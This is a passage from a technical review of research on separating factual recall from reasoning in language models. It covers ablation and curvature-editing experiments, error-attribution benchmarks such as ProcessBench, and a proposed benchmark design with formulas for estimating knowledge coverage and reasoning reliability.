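Sternberg's test still needs a change that improves knowledge coverage without affecting reasoning, and training for direct recall could be that change. *Beyond Reasoning* shows that this training improves coverage, but its main results include no test of reasoning with the facts supplied. Ma and Hewitt's model, which did write out its reasoning during training, also got better at mathematics. Testing reasoning with the facts supplied, before and after training for direct recall, would show whether knowledge coverage and reasoning can change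 independently.

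## Evidence from inside the models

Training experiments test whether one ability can improve without the other. They don't show whether recall and reasoning happen in different parts of a model, so some researchers have looked for those parts directly.

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Many researchers think the feed-forward blocks store most of a model's facts.

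Researchers can record the activity of parts of a model while it answers questions, or they can change those parts and check which answers change. Recording is easier, but a part can be active without affecting the answer, so changing the part is a better test of whether the answer depends on it.

### Removing the parts that few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for parts of a model that matter for only a few texts. Their method uses the curvature of the loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and its curvature is how sharply it rises when the parameters change slightly in a particular direction.

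When the loss is averaged over many texts, it should look flat along parameter directions used for one memorised passage and curved along directions used for many texts. For example, suppose a small change to the parameters in one direction adds 10 to the loss on a single memorised poem and nothing on 9,999 other texts, while a change of the same size in another direction adds 0.1 on every text. The first direction is 100 times steeper for the poem, but it adds only 0.001 on average over all 10,000 texts, which makes it 100 times flatter than the second.

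The researchers applied this to OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters and public training data:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and split the parameters of its feed-forward blocks into components.
2. They estimated each component's average curvature by multiplying how strongly text activates its input by how strongly the loss depends on its output.
3. In three of the 32 layers, they kept the most curved components until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

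Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4%. These are some of its scores on ordinary tests:

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with the relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
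| Multi-step arithmetic, from BBH | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| Boolean expressions, from BBH | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The TriviaQA rows are the most useful comparison, because only the source of the facts differs. The edit lowered the score by 13 points when the model had to recall the answer and by 4 when it could read the answer. The edit also affected rarer kinds of fact more. Accuracy on a country's largest city barely changed, while accuracy on a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value.

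A second editing method, which Merullo and colleagues included for comparison, suggests that damage to a model doesn't always hurt recall more than reasoning. This method harmed general text prediction slightly more than the curvature edit did, but it lowered closed-book TriviaQA scores by only 1.4 points. It lowered BBH scores by 3.6 points, compared with 2.4 for the curvature edit. The two edits aren't perfectly matched, since the second changed the model's ranking of likely next tokens less.

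The evidence that logic survived is weaker than it looks. On BBH questions about three, five and seven shuffled objects, the original model scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2%, about what guessing would give, so those scores had little room to fall. The gain on Boolean expressions may not reflect better logic. In the published example of an improvement, the edited model reaches the right final answer but wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true.

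### Whether procedures count as knowledge

Arithmetic complicates the split between recall and reasoning, because most people would call it reasoning, yet it suffered at least as much as recall. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, up to 20 + 80 + 160, and then gave 220 instead of 260. Errors accumulate in word problems because they need several calculations, but accuracy on single two-digit sums also fell sharply.

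A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it uses for few other texts. Both would look flat on average, and Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell which is right. In the formula cᵏ × rⁿ, the edit lowered c, but it also lowered r on any question that involves calculation.

A broader objection is that procedures are knowledge too. To find the slope of the line through (2, 3) and (6, 11), a model has to know that slope is the change in height divided by the change in distance, here 8 / 4 = 2. A model that never learned this rule will fail even though the question supplies both points. On a test that supplies the facts, this failure would be scored as a reasoning error.

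Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied where such procedures come from. They used two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data. For each document, they estimated how much the probability of a model's answer would change if that document had been given more weight in training. To check the method, they removed the documents with the highest estimates from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

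They used 40 factual questions per model, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions on simple arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. The two kinds of question drew on documents differently:

- For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one). For reasoning questions it almost never did, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample.
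- A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers. Different factual questions relied on mostly different documents.
- The influential documents for reasoning often showed how to solve that type of problem, in formulas or code.

So the models seem to have learned general methods for these problems rather than looking up the answers. This doesn't contradict the editing result, because a model can have specialised machinery for sums without storing a table of answers. The study covers only three easy kinds of mathematics, on which the models were at least 80% accurate, and it can't show whether a method learned for one kind of problem helps with another.

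*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) takes the idea further by pretraining models on sequences generated by algorithms. These sequences contain no facts about the world, but certain types significantly improved specific reasoning skills.

Procedures are therefore knowledge in the sense that a model has to learn them. But a model can use one procedure, unlike one fact, to answer any number of questions. That seems a good enough reason to count procedures as part of reasoning. If we do, reasoning accuracy measures both whether a model has learned the right procedure and how reliably it carries it out.

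### Disabling one ability at a time

Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit hurt recall and spared logic, but they had no edit with the opposite effect. Fartale and colleagues tried to produce both effects. They recorded the activity of Qwen2.5-7B on recall and reasoning questions, used the largest differences to pick a set of components for each type of question, and disabled each set in turn. They also disabled a random set of the same size, a control that Kim and colleagues' study of damaged parameters seemed to need.

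| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

This is a two-way dissociation, but the experiment used only 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. A 15% drop is therefore four or five questions, and a 2% change is less than one, so these figures are presumably averages over several runs. The abstract describes a consistent pattern across three families of models, but the methods section describes experiments on only one model.

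Some of the reasoning questions were also poor tests of reasoning. One asks which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe. The supplied facts are unnecessary, because almost any model can recall that Paris is in Europe.

### A separate memory for facts

Another way to test for specialised parts is to build one into a model. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek added a lookup table called Engram to a language model. Engram takes the last two or three tokens of text, finds the matching entries in a huge table of learned numbers, and feeds them into the model at two of its layers. A gate controls how much of each entry gets through.

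Standard models waste layers on recognising familiar phrases. In one analysis, a model took about six layers to represent "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a person. In the first layers, it represented only Wales, the country.

The researchers compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same text. Both were mixtures of experts, and one gave up 17 of its 72 selectable experts to make room for the table. These are their scores:

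| Test | Without Engram | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (recall) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA (recall) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | 60.6 | 64.0 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

Engram, a memory intended for facts, raised reasoning scores the most and scores on the two purest recall tests the least. The small gains in recall make sense if storage depends on the total number of parameters, which was the same in both models. The larger gain in reasoning probably comes from having more layers left for everything else, since the fifth layer of the model with Engram resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without it.

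Cheng and colleagues then switched off the table in the trained model, which kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts. That may be too strong, because the model had also learned to rely on the table to recognise names. Without it, the model might fail to identify the Princess of Wales even if the facts about her were stored elsewhere.

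These results suggest that recall and reasoning can take place in partly separate parts of a model and still compete for the same layers. If so, a change that lets one use fewer layers will help the other.

The benefits are less consistent when the memory is added to an already trained model. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added Engram to two existing models and tested them on biology laboratory procedures and chemistry problems about molecules. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 46% to 53% on questions about procedures, stayed at 22% on putting steps in order, and fell from 63% to 56% on one molecule test. Adding the memory to a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned for biology cut its accuracy on the procedure questions from 60% to 39%.

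The effect also depended on which layer received the memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the middle layers were best for questions about procedures, but the model ordered steps best with no memory. Bi and colleagues suggest that the memory lookup can supply a missing association on one question and disrupt sound reasoning on another. In chemistry, it raised scores by 4.7 points on questions where the original model's reasoning failed, but lowered them by about 4 points on questions where the original model's answers varied from run to run.

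### Recording activity without changing it

Wang and colleagues looked for differences between recall and reasoning in unmodified models. They sorted 24 benchmarks into 8 that mainly need knowledge and 16 that mainly need reasoning. They then measured what share of the values in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B were close to zero at the last token of each question.

The benchmarks differed most in the lower layers. But when the researchers ended every question with the same word, "Answer:", the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed substantially. Much of the original pattern had come from how each benchmark's questions ended. The knowledge and reasoning groups didn't differ significantly before or after this change. Fartale and colleagues also compared activity at the final token in the same model, so the wording of their questions may have affected which components they picked.

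Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from the model's internal state before it wrote anything. The classifier worked much better on a science quiz, SciQ, than on maths or logic questions, even when they swapped the prompt templates for the two kinds of question. This is probably because the model hadn't computed the maths answers yet. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39% on the maths questions with ordinary prompting and 83% with a chain of thought, but about 95% on SciQ either way. The classifier therefore shows when an answer becomes available, but not which parts of the model produced it.

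One signal did distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model's attention fluctuated more between spread out and concentrated while it was writing a wrong answer. This was true for science, maths and logic questions, so the signal can flag a likely error, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a missing fact or a faulty reasoning step.

The study also found that, across 16 models, knowledge scores rose more steadily with size than reasoning scores did, in line with Li's results. But the reasoning tests included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which also require a lot of knowledge, and the pattern doesn't hold on every test. For example, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 18 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter version on medical exam questions, 11 points higher on GSM8K and 23 points higher on a set of competition mathematics problems.

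Finally, the researchers replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell by a median of 35 points across six models, two benchmarks and two prompt styles, and the drop was significant in all 24 combinations. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only about one point. They take this as a sign that models match options instead of deriving answers, and that a chain of thought only partly corrects this.

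However, a model that avoids choosing "none of the above" would produce both results, because its accuracy would not fall when that option is wrong but would fall sharply when it is right. Asking the same questions without options would help separate this bias from a failure to derive the answer.

### Where the division lies

Fartale and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers support recall and later ones support reasoning, and Yang, Gao and Wu make a similar division in their study of fast and slow thinking. The detailed results fit this division poorly. Fartale and colleagues found only layers 1, 2 and 18 out of 28 to be consistently specialised for reasoning, and two of those are among the earliest. The curvature edit changed layers 23 to 25 out of 32, which are late layers, and it damaged recall but left logic mostly intact.

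If recall and logic do use different parts of a model, those parts seem to be in the same layers. The specialisation is only partial, since arithmetic got worse along with recall, and a memory built for facts improved reasoning.

Recorded activity is weaker evidence than interventions, which alter the model. A difference in activity may come from a question's wording or difficulty, and information that a classifier can read from a layer may play no part in the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their signals show associations, not causes, because they didn't alter the models. So far, though, the convincing intervention shows an effect in only one direction, and the one that shows effects in both directions is based on 60 questions.

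## Finding the step at which an answer went wrong

Disabling part of a model shows how its scores change on average, but not what went wrong in a particular answer. If the model wrote a chain of thought, a developer can look for the mistake there. This is called error attribution, and it involves finding the first wrong step and identifying its cause, such as a missing fact or a slip in reasoning. Researchers have worked much more carefully on finding errors than on identifying their causes, although the cause would show whether knowledge or reasoning failed.

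### One wrong fact and four valid steps

Suppose a model answers the Tokyo question, where it is 10:30 on a Tuesday morning in January, like this:

1. Tokyo is nine hours ahead of UTC.
2. New York is six hours behind UTC.
3. The difference is 9 + 6 = 15 hours.
4. New York's clocks are behind Tokyo's, so the 15 hours must come off.
5. Fifteen hours before 10:30 a.m. is 7:30 p.m.
6. That goes back past midnight, so it is Monday.

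New York is five hours behind UTC, so step 2 is false, and the right answer is 8:30 on Monday evening. Steps 3 to 6 are valid given what the model had already written. The number of steps counted as wrong depends on the marking scheme. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels only the first error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or builds on an earlier mistake. A school examiner who gives follow-through marks would penalise only step 2.

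| Step | First error only | Strict rule | Follow-through marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tokyo's offset | No error | Right | Right |
| 2. New York's offset | First error | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3. Difference | No label | Wrong | Right |
| 4. Direction | No label | Right | Right |
| 5. Time | No label | Wrong | Right |
| 6. Day | No label | Wrong | Right |

The model gets all four reasoning steps (3 to 6) right with follow-through marks, but only one under the strict rule. The strict rule marks even "Monday", the correct day, as wrong because it depends on the 15 hours. Pandit and colleagues adopted the strict rule because they were marking competition proofs, where a solution has to be right throughout to earn full marks. Follow-through marks are better for estimating reasoning accuracy because they don't count a reasoning step as wrong for relying on a false fact.

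The sentence at step 2 doesn't show whether missing knowledge caused the error. The model may have stored the wrong offset, or stored the right one and failed to recall it. It may also have recalled five hours and added one for daylight saving, which doesn't apply in January. That would be a reasoning error.

### Finding the first error

In *ProcessBench*, a model reads a maths problem and a step-by-step solution, and must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The test has 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight models, on problems from grade-school to olympiad level. Some of those models wrote many short paragraphs and others a few long ones, so Zheng and colleagues had another model divide every solution into steps of similar size. The number of steps n in cᵏ × rⁿ therefore depends partly on how the solution is divided.

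The score combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions that it passes as sound. Then

score = 2ab / (a + b)

A model with a = 60% and b = 90% scores 72%. A model that marks every solution correct has b = 100% but a = 0, so it scores zero. Among the models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average score, 87.9, and GPT-4o scored 61.9.

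Zheng and colleagues stop marking a solution at its first error because it is unclear how to mark the later steps. For example, if a solution finds x = 2 when x is 3, the later algebra may be done correctly even though every number in it is wrong.

First errors are also enough to estimate r. Each solution tests a model's steps up to and including its first error, so

r = 1 − (first errors / steps up to and including them)

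where a solution with no error counts all its steps. Suppose Model A, with r = 0.90, answers 1,000 four-step questions with the facts supplied. Its first error comes at step 1 in 100 solutions, at step 2 in 90, at step 3 in 81 and at step 4 in about 73. That makes 344 errors in 3,439 steps, which gives back 0.90, and nobody had to decide how to mark the steps after an error.

Among solutions with the right final answer, annotators also found an error in 3.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Judging a model by its final answers therefore overstates how well it reasons, and more so on hard problems. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions when annotators couldn't agree.

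### Errors that come to light later

Finding errors in stronger models' work is harder. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and mathematically trained annotators marked all 1,860 steps. GPT-5 was the best at finding the first error, scoring 69.7 on the same kind of measure as in *ProcessBench*. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.5, compared with 58.0 on *ProcessBench*. Weaker models failed mostly by accepting almost every step. GPT-5's score rose to 75.7 when it judged each step in turn and the researchers took the first step it rejected as its answer.

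*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as judges of agents that use tools such as search engines. Annotators labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 records of the agents' work as helpful, neutral or wrong. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on, gave 81.6% of steps the same label as the annotators. It agreed with them on which step was the first error, or that there was no error, in only 65.8% of records.

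Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake leads to a series of others, and that it is easier to see that later steps are wrong than to trace them to their source. Their marking rule probably widens the gap too, because every step that depends on an error counts as wrong until the agent corrects it. If a ten-step record goes wrong at step 3 and never recovers, a judge that accepts the first three steps and rejects the rest gets nine of the ten labels right but misses the first error.

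The share of correct steps can also make a weak model look better than it is. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had the lowest success rate of the five agents, but a relatively high share of its steps were correct. This was because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, which left less time for errors to accumulate.

Many automatic checkers read a solution in order, check whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and mark the first step that doesn't as the error. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (September 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that a wrong step can look plausible and cause a visible contradiction only later. Their method also checks whether each step gives a valid basis for the next one. Where the two checks disagree, it divides that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks again. A model then lists up to five steps where the error may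 have started, rewrites each one, checks whether the new version fits the steps around it, and picks the most likely source.

The researchers compared the method with a forward-only checker, using four different models to run both. The table shows the range across those models.

| | Forward-only | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths: first errors found | 68–80% | 68–81% |
| Medical reasoning: first errors found | 12–34% | 27–42% |
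| Medical reasoning: sound solutions passed | 59–88% | 49–87% |

The gain in medicine is large, but with all four models the method also rejected more solutions that were sound, so part of the gain comes from a greater tendency to flag errors. The clearest support for the idea comes from a sum-building task of adjustable length. The two methods were about equal on the shortest problems, but on the longest the new method scored 56.5% and the other 46.6%.

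Step 2 of the Tokyo solution is this kind of error, and no other step contradicts it. A checker can redo 9 + 6, but it can catch the false offset only if it has the correct one. Automatic checkers are therefore probably worse at finding knowledge errors than reasoning errors, unless they can look facts up. The low medical scores are consistent with this, although the researchers created the medical errors by corrupting existing solutions, and such errors may be harder to spot than natural ones.

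### How far people agree

All these scores are measured against human labels, which are taken as correct, so it matters how often people agree. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues had at least three people mark the first error in each of 300 solutions for four tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction and multi-step arithmetic. The annotators had no special expertise. Their agreement was between 0.979 and 0.998, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

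The researchers chose those tasks because the mistakes would be unambiguous. In *ProcessBench*, annotators with doctoral-level mathematics often disagreed. Three of them checked each solution, with a fourth and fifth added if necessary, until three gave the same answer. Among the flawed solutions kept after this process, the first three annotators had agreed on 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH and 66.7% of those from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Among the sound solutions, they had agreed on 80.1% and 95.9%.

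Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.767. They had seen labels from three language models as a reference, which could have made them agree more often. A separate group labelled 100 of the records without seeing the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, so the influence was probably modest.

These figures don't measure agreement about the causes of errors. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask their annotators for the type of error because they thought classifying errors was intractable. Tyen and colleagues found near-perfect agreement, but their four tasks require almost no facts beyond those in the question. People who agree on where an error occurred in a sorting task may still disagree about whether a doctor's wrong diagnosis came from ignorance or bad inference.

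### Breakdowns by hand

Researchers have nonetheless tried to count the causes of errors by reading wrong answers. In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) examined GPT-4's solutions to 100 problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes and found errors in 80. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had experts judge 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers on the MMLU-Pro test.

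| Cause | GPT-4, 80 flawed solutions | GPT-4o, 120 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge or concepts | 43% | 35% |
| Calculation | 38% | 12% |
| Other reasoning | 19% | 39% |
| Anything else | 1% | 14% |

For GPT-4, "other reasoning" means what Arora and colleagues call grounding, in which the model has the right concept but applies it wrongly. In one example, GPT-4 counted the electrons around a bromine atom and got minus three left over. For GPT-4o, "anything else" includes giving no answer, misreading the question and errors in the test itself.

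Both models are old now, and the percentages aren't very precise. With 120 answers, the margin of error on 39% is about nine points either way, so the figures don't show that GPT-4o made more reasoning errors than knowledge errors. Percentages like these also don't describe a model's abilities, for deeper reasons.

The share of errors that are knowledge errors depends on the questions as well as the model. On questions with two facts and four steps, 24% of Model A's errors are knowledge errors. On questions with two facts and one step, Model A lacks a fact just as often but has fewer chances to make a reasoning error, so the share rises to 52%. On the four-step questions, 88% of Model B's errors would be knowledge errors.

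Error breakdowns also depend on how the wrong answers were chosen. In a more recent breakdown, Li and colleagues attributed 90% of failures to insufficient reasoning, but they covered only SciReas-Pro questions. Their method of selecting those questions removes most of the cases where the model didn't know the necessary fact.

Error labels also depend on the labeller's categories. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote that there is no general method for solving a certain differential equation and then looked for a special solution. Arora and colleagues count this as a conceptual error because the model didn't retrieve the procedure it needed, but anyone who counts procedures as part of reasoning would call it a reasoning error. Wang and colleagues' examples of missing knowledge include wrong financial calculations, which could just as easily be labelled calculation errors.

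Arora and colleagues also recorded only the first error they noticed in each solution. Facts usually enter a solution before the steps that use them, so this rule inflates the share of errors attributed to knowledge. When Model A lacks a fact, there is a 34% chance that it would also have made an error in one of the four steps, and that error would not be counted.

### Answers with more than one cause

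In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the facts of a case and a set of written rules, such as a policy or contract, and asked for a decision with reasons. They then checked each response for several kinds of failure. In one example, two responses correctly rejected a claim, but only one gave the right reason, which was lack of coverage. The other cited a missed deadline that a valid waiver had excused.

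An automatic process extracted the reasons from each response and checked them at four layers:

- Rule use: whether the response relies on the rules that govern each judgment.
- Condition: whether it states every judgment the rules require, and gets each one right.
- Evidence: whether facts from the case support those judgments.
- Aggregation: whether it combines all the required judgments in the way the rules say.

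On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions failed at one or more layers. The rate ranged from 24.8% for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Of the correct decisions with incomplete reasons, 35.9% failed at two or more layers, so a single label for each response would have left out at least one of their failures.

To combine the failures into one profile, Zhao and colleagues divide each response equally among the layers it failed. Suppose that, of ten responses, six fail only at rule use and four fail at both rule use and evidence. A labeller who records one cause per response, and always picks rule use when it applies, would report 100% rule use. Equal division gives 80% rule use and 20% evidence. Counting how often each layer fails gives 100% and 40%. These figures add up to more than 100%, but they are the most informative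 of the three results because they show that evidence went wrong in four responses out of ten. Zhao and colleagues caution that their profiles show where weaknesses lie but don't isolate the causes.

Their standard is strict. When one unmet condition is enough to reject a claim, a response can validly stop there, but they may still count its reasons as incomplete. Brevity doesn't seem to be the main cause of incomplete reasons, though. When they told the models to state every condition, rule and piece of evidence, the share of correct decisions with incomplete reasons fell by only 2.0 points in free prose and 1.3 in a structured format. Expert reviewers agreed with the automatic labels on 87% of a sample of responses.

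Language models are poor at spotting incomplete reasons. When the decision was correct, the best of eighteen existing judges scored 57% at telling complete reasons from incomplete ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the researchers' labels scored 69%.

The test gave the models all the rules and facts, so these are different kinds of errors in using those facts, not gaps in stored knowledge. A closed-book version would also need to check for facts the model couldn't recall.

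### Scoring the whole chain

A grader who marks every step can give one solution separate scores for knowledge and reasoning. In the Tokyo solution, one of the two stated facts is true, so the knowledge score is 50%. All four reasoning steps are valid given what came before, so the reasoning score is 100%. The knowledge score covers only the facts a model writes down, so a model could raise it by stating many easy, irrelevant facts.

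Valid steps can be useless too, as when a model restates the question. Information gain, a standard quantity in information theory, can measure how much a step helps. The grader has a reference model estimate the probability of the right answer before and after reading the step:

gain = log₂(probability after) − log₂(probability before)

If a step raises the reference model's probability for the correct answer from 1/8 to 1/2, its information gain is two bits. If step 2 of the Tokyo solution shifts probability from the correct answer to 7:30, its gain is negative. Information gain measures progress towards the answer, and a recalled fact can contribute as much as an inference. It measures reasoning only if the grader has already separated steps that recall facts from steps that use them.

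### Repairing the suspect step

To find out whether a step caused a wrong answer, a tester can correct that step, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes. In the Tokyo solution, the tester would change "six hours" to "five hours", delete everything after it, and have the model continue.

Tyen and colleagues did something close to this with Google's PaLM 2. In its solutions to five tasks, they went back to the first error the annotators had marked and had the model rewrite that step until the result was different, trying up to eight times, and then complete the solution. As a comparison, they did the same at a randomly chosen step. The table shows how many of the originally wrong answers became right.

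| Task | Rewriting the first error | Rewriting a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Rewriting the first error worked better than rewriting a random step on every task, so the marked step usually mattered. Most answers still stayed wrong. PaLM 2 had to find its own correction, so the new step could also be wrong, and the model could make new mistakes afterwards. The comparison with random steps is essential because rerunning any part of a solution gives the model another chance. Without it, we would credit the repair with a gain of up to 22 points that came partly from luck.

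With a few more reruns, a tester could also use repair to name the cause. Here is an invented result for the Tokyo solution, with 20 reruns of each kind:

| Where the model restarts | Right answers |
|---|---|
| After step 2 as written | 1 of 20 |
| After step 1, with nothing corrected | 8 of 20 |
| After step 2, with the offset corrected | 18 of 20 |

Correcting one fact raises the score from 1 to 18, so the false offset caused most of the failure, and the model reasons well from the right facts. The 8 right answers from a fresh start suggest that the model has the true offset stored but doesn't always recall it. If the fresh start had never produced the right answer, the model would more likely lack the fact. The tester should correct only the fact, because a replacement step that also worked out the difference would do some of the reasoning for the model.

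Repairing one step at a time can fail when a solution has two errors. Suppose the model had used the wrong offset and forgotten to change the day, and so answered 7:30 on Tuesday evening. Correcting only the offset gives 8:30 on Tuesday, and correcting only the day gives 7:30 on Monday. Both answers are still wrong, so neither repair seems to matter, but correcting both errors gives the right answer. A tester who suspects several steps has to correct them in combination.

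Wang and colleagues' method from September 2026 also rewrites suspect steps, but it checks only whether the new step fits the steps around it. It doesn't continue the solution to a final answer, so it can't show whether the step changed the answer.

### When the written steps mislead

Repair depends on the model using what it writes. Zhao and colleagues note that the reasons a model states can differ from the factors that led to its decision. A model that can combine facts without writing out the steps, as GPT-6 Astra does, may reach an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. Correcting one of those steps might not change the answer, even if the false fact in it did cause the error. The many right answers with faulty working in *ProcessBench* may also have been reached before the steps were written, although some of those faults were probably gaps in the justification that did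 not affect the answer.

Models also correct themselves. A model might write that New York is six hours behind UTC and two lines later correct the figure to five. If its answer was wrong because it then failed to change the day, an annotator looking for the earliest wrong step would mark the six-hour offset, even though that error didn't affect the answer. The useful label for explaining a wrong answer is the earliest error that the model never corrected. Fan and colleagues' rule comes close to this, because steps stop counting as wrong once the agent corrects the mistake, and the correction counts as a good step.

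Models with reasoning training go back over their work much more often than models did in 2023, so they are more likely to undo a tester's repair. When Arora and colleagues asked GPT-4 that year to check its 80 flawed solutions, it found no error in 46 of them and properly fixed two. A newer model might read the repaired step, "five hours behind", and decide that it should be six after all. Its new answer would then be wrong even though the repair was right, so the tester has to read what the model wrote after the repaired step as well as check its answer.

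## Designing a benchmark that measures each ability

Tracing a wrong answer to its cause takes a lot of work, and annotators often disagree about the cause. A tester can avoid some of that work by writing each question in versions that differ only in what the model has to know. Few benchmarks do this. HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question revision of the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam, comes closer than most, since Artificial Analysis describes it as half reasoning questions and half knowledge questions. But the halves contain different questions, which may differ in more than the ability they test.

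### Four versions of one question

The design starts with questions whose facts and steps the tester can list, such as the Tokyo one, and asks each in four versions.

| Cities in the question | Time zones supplied? | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo and New York | No | Knowledge and reasoning together |
| Tokyo and New York | Yes | Mostly reasoning |
| Two invented cities | Yes | Reasoning without help from memory |
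| Two invented cities | No | Guessing |

Supplying the time zones keeps the tester from mistaking a missing fact for bad reasoning. The tester should also include some irrelevant facts, such as the time zones of Cairo and Mumbai, so that the model still has to pick out the right ones. The list should leave out any steps of the solution. KRUX's lists of facts sometimes included such steps, which made the facts look more valuable than they were.

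The invented cities, an idea from *SynthWorlds*, help detect memorised answers. The two versions that supply the facts need the same four steps, so the model should score about the same on both. If it scores much higher on the real cities, it is probably drawing on something it remembers. If it scores lower on them, its memory may be interfering. On the last version, the model should score close to zero unless it can guess.

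### Checks on facts, errors and refusals

| Element | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Ask for each needed fact separately, in several wordings | Counting a lucky guess as knowledge |
| Label the earliest error that the model never corrected, and allow several causes | Blaming one cause for an answer that failed in two ways |
| Count "I don't know" apart from wrong answers, then ask again and require an answer | Treating caution as ignorance |
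| Fix the thinking setting and report it | Comparing two settings instead of two models |
| Ask every question several times | Treating an occasional slip as a permanent gap |

The separate fact checks also give a second estimate of knowledge coverage, which helps when the main calculation goes wrong. Labeling errors takes the most work because people have to read the solutions, so a tester might label only a random sample of wrong answers. The four versions already show how much knowledge and reasoning each contribute, so the labels can be used to identify which kinds of step go wrong.

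### Recovering c and r

The formula from the first section, accuracy = cᵏ × rⁿ, can run backwards. Supplying the facts leaves only rⁿ, and dividing the closed-book score by the facts-supplied score leaves only cᵏ:

r = (facts-supplied score)^(1/n)

c = (closed-book score / facts-supplied score)^(1/k)

Models A and B answer questions with two facts and four steps. Their scores give

- Model A: r = 0.656^(1/4) = 0.90 and c = (0.592 / 0.656)^(1/2) = 0.95
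- Model B: r = 0.922^(1/4) = 0.98 and c = (0.590 / 0.922)^(1/2) = 0.80

Miscounting the steps makes r wrong but doesn't affect c, because the number of steps cancels out of c. Miscounting the facts does affect c. For example, if Model A actually needed only one fact per question, its c would be 0.90.

Guessing inflates both estimates. With four answer options, Model A would score 69.4% closed-book and 74.2% with the facts, which would give c = 0.97 and r = 0.93. The version with invented cities and no time zones measures the guessing rate g, here 25%, if the model must answer every question. Replacing each score with (score − g) / (1 − g) then recovers the scores without guessing, 59.2% and 65.6%.

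Psychometricians record which skills each question requires in a table called a Q-matrix, and *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to language models. Here, the tester's list of facts and steps serves as the Q-matrix. If the questions need different numbers of facts and steps, the tester can fit c and r to all the answers together.

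### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that a tester might have asked, so a model's score depends partly on which ones made it in. For a score p on N questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p) / N), and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin. For Model A's closed-book score on 400 questions, that is

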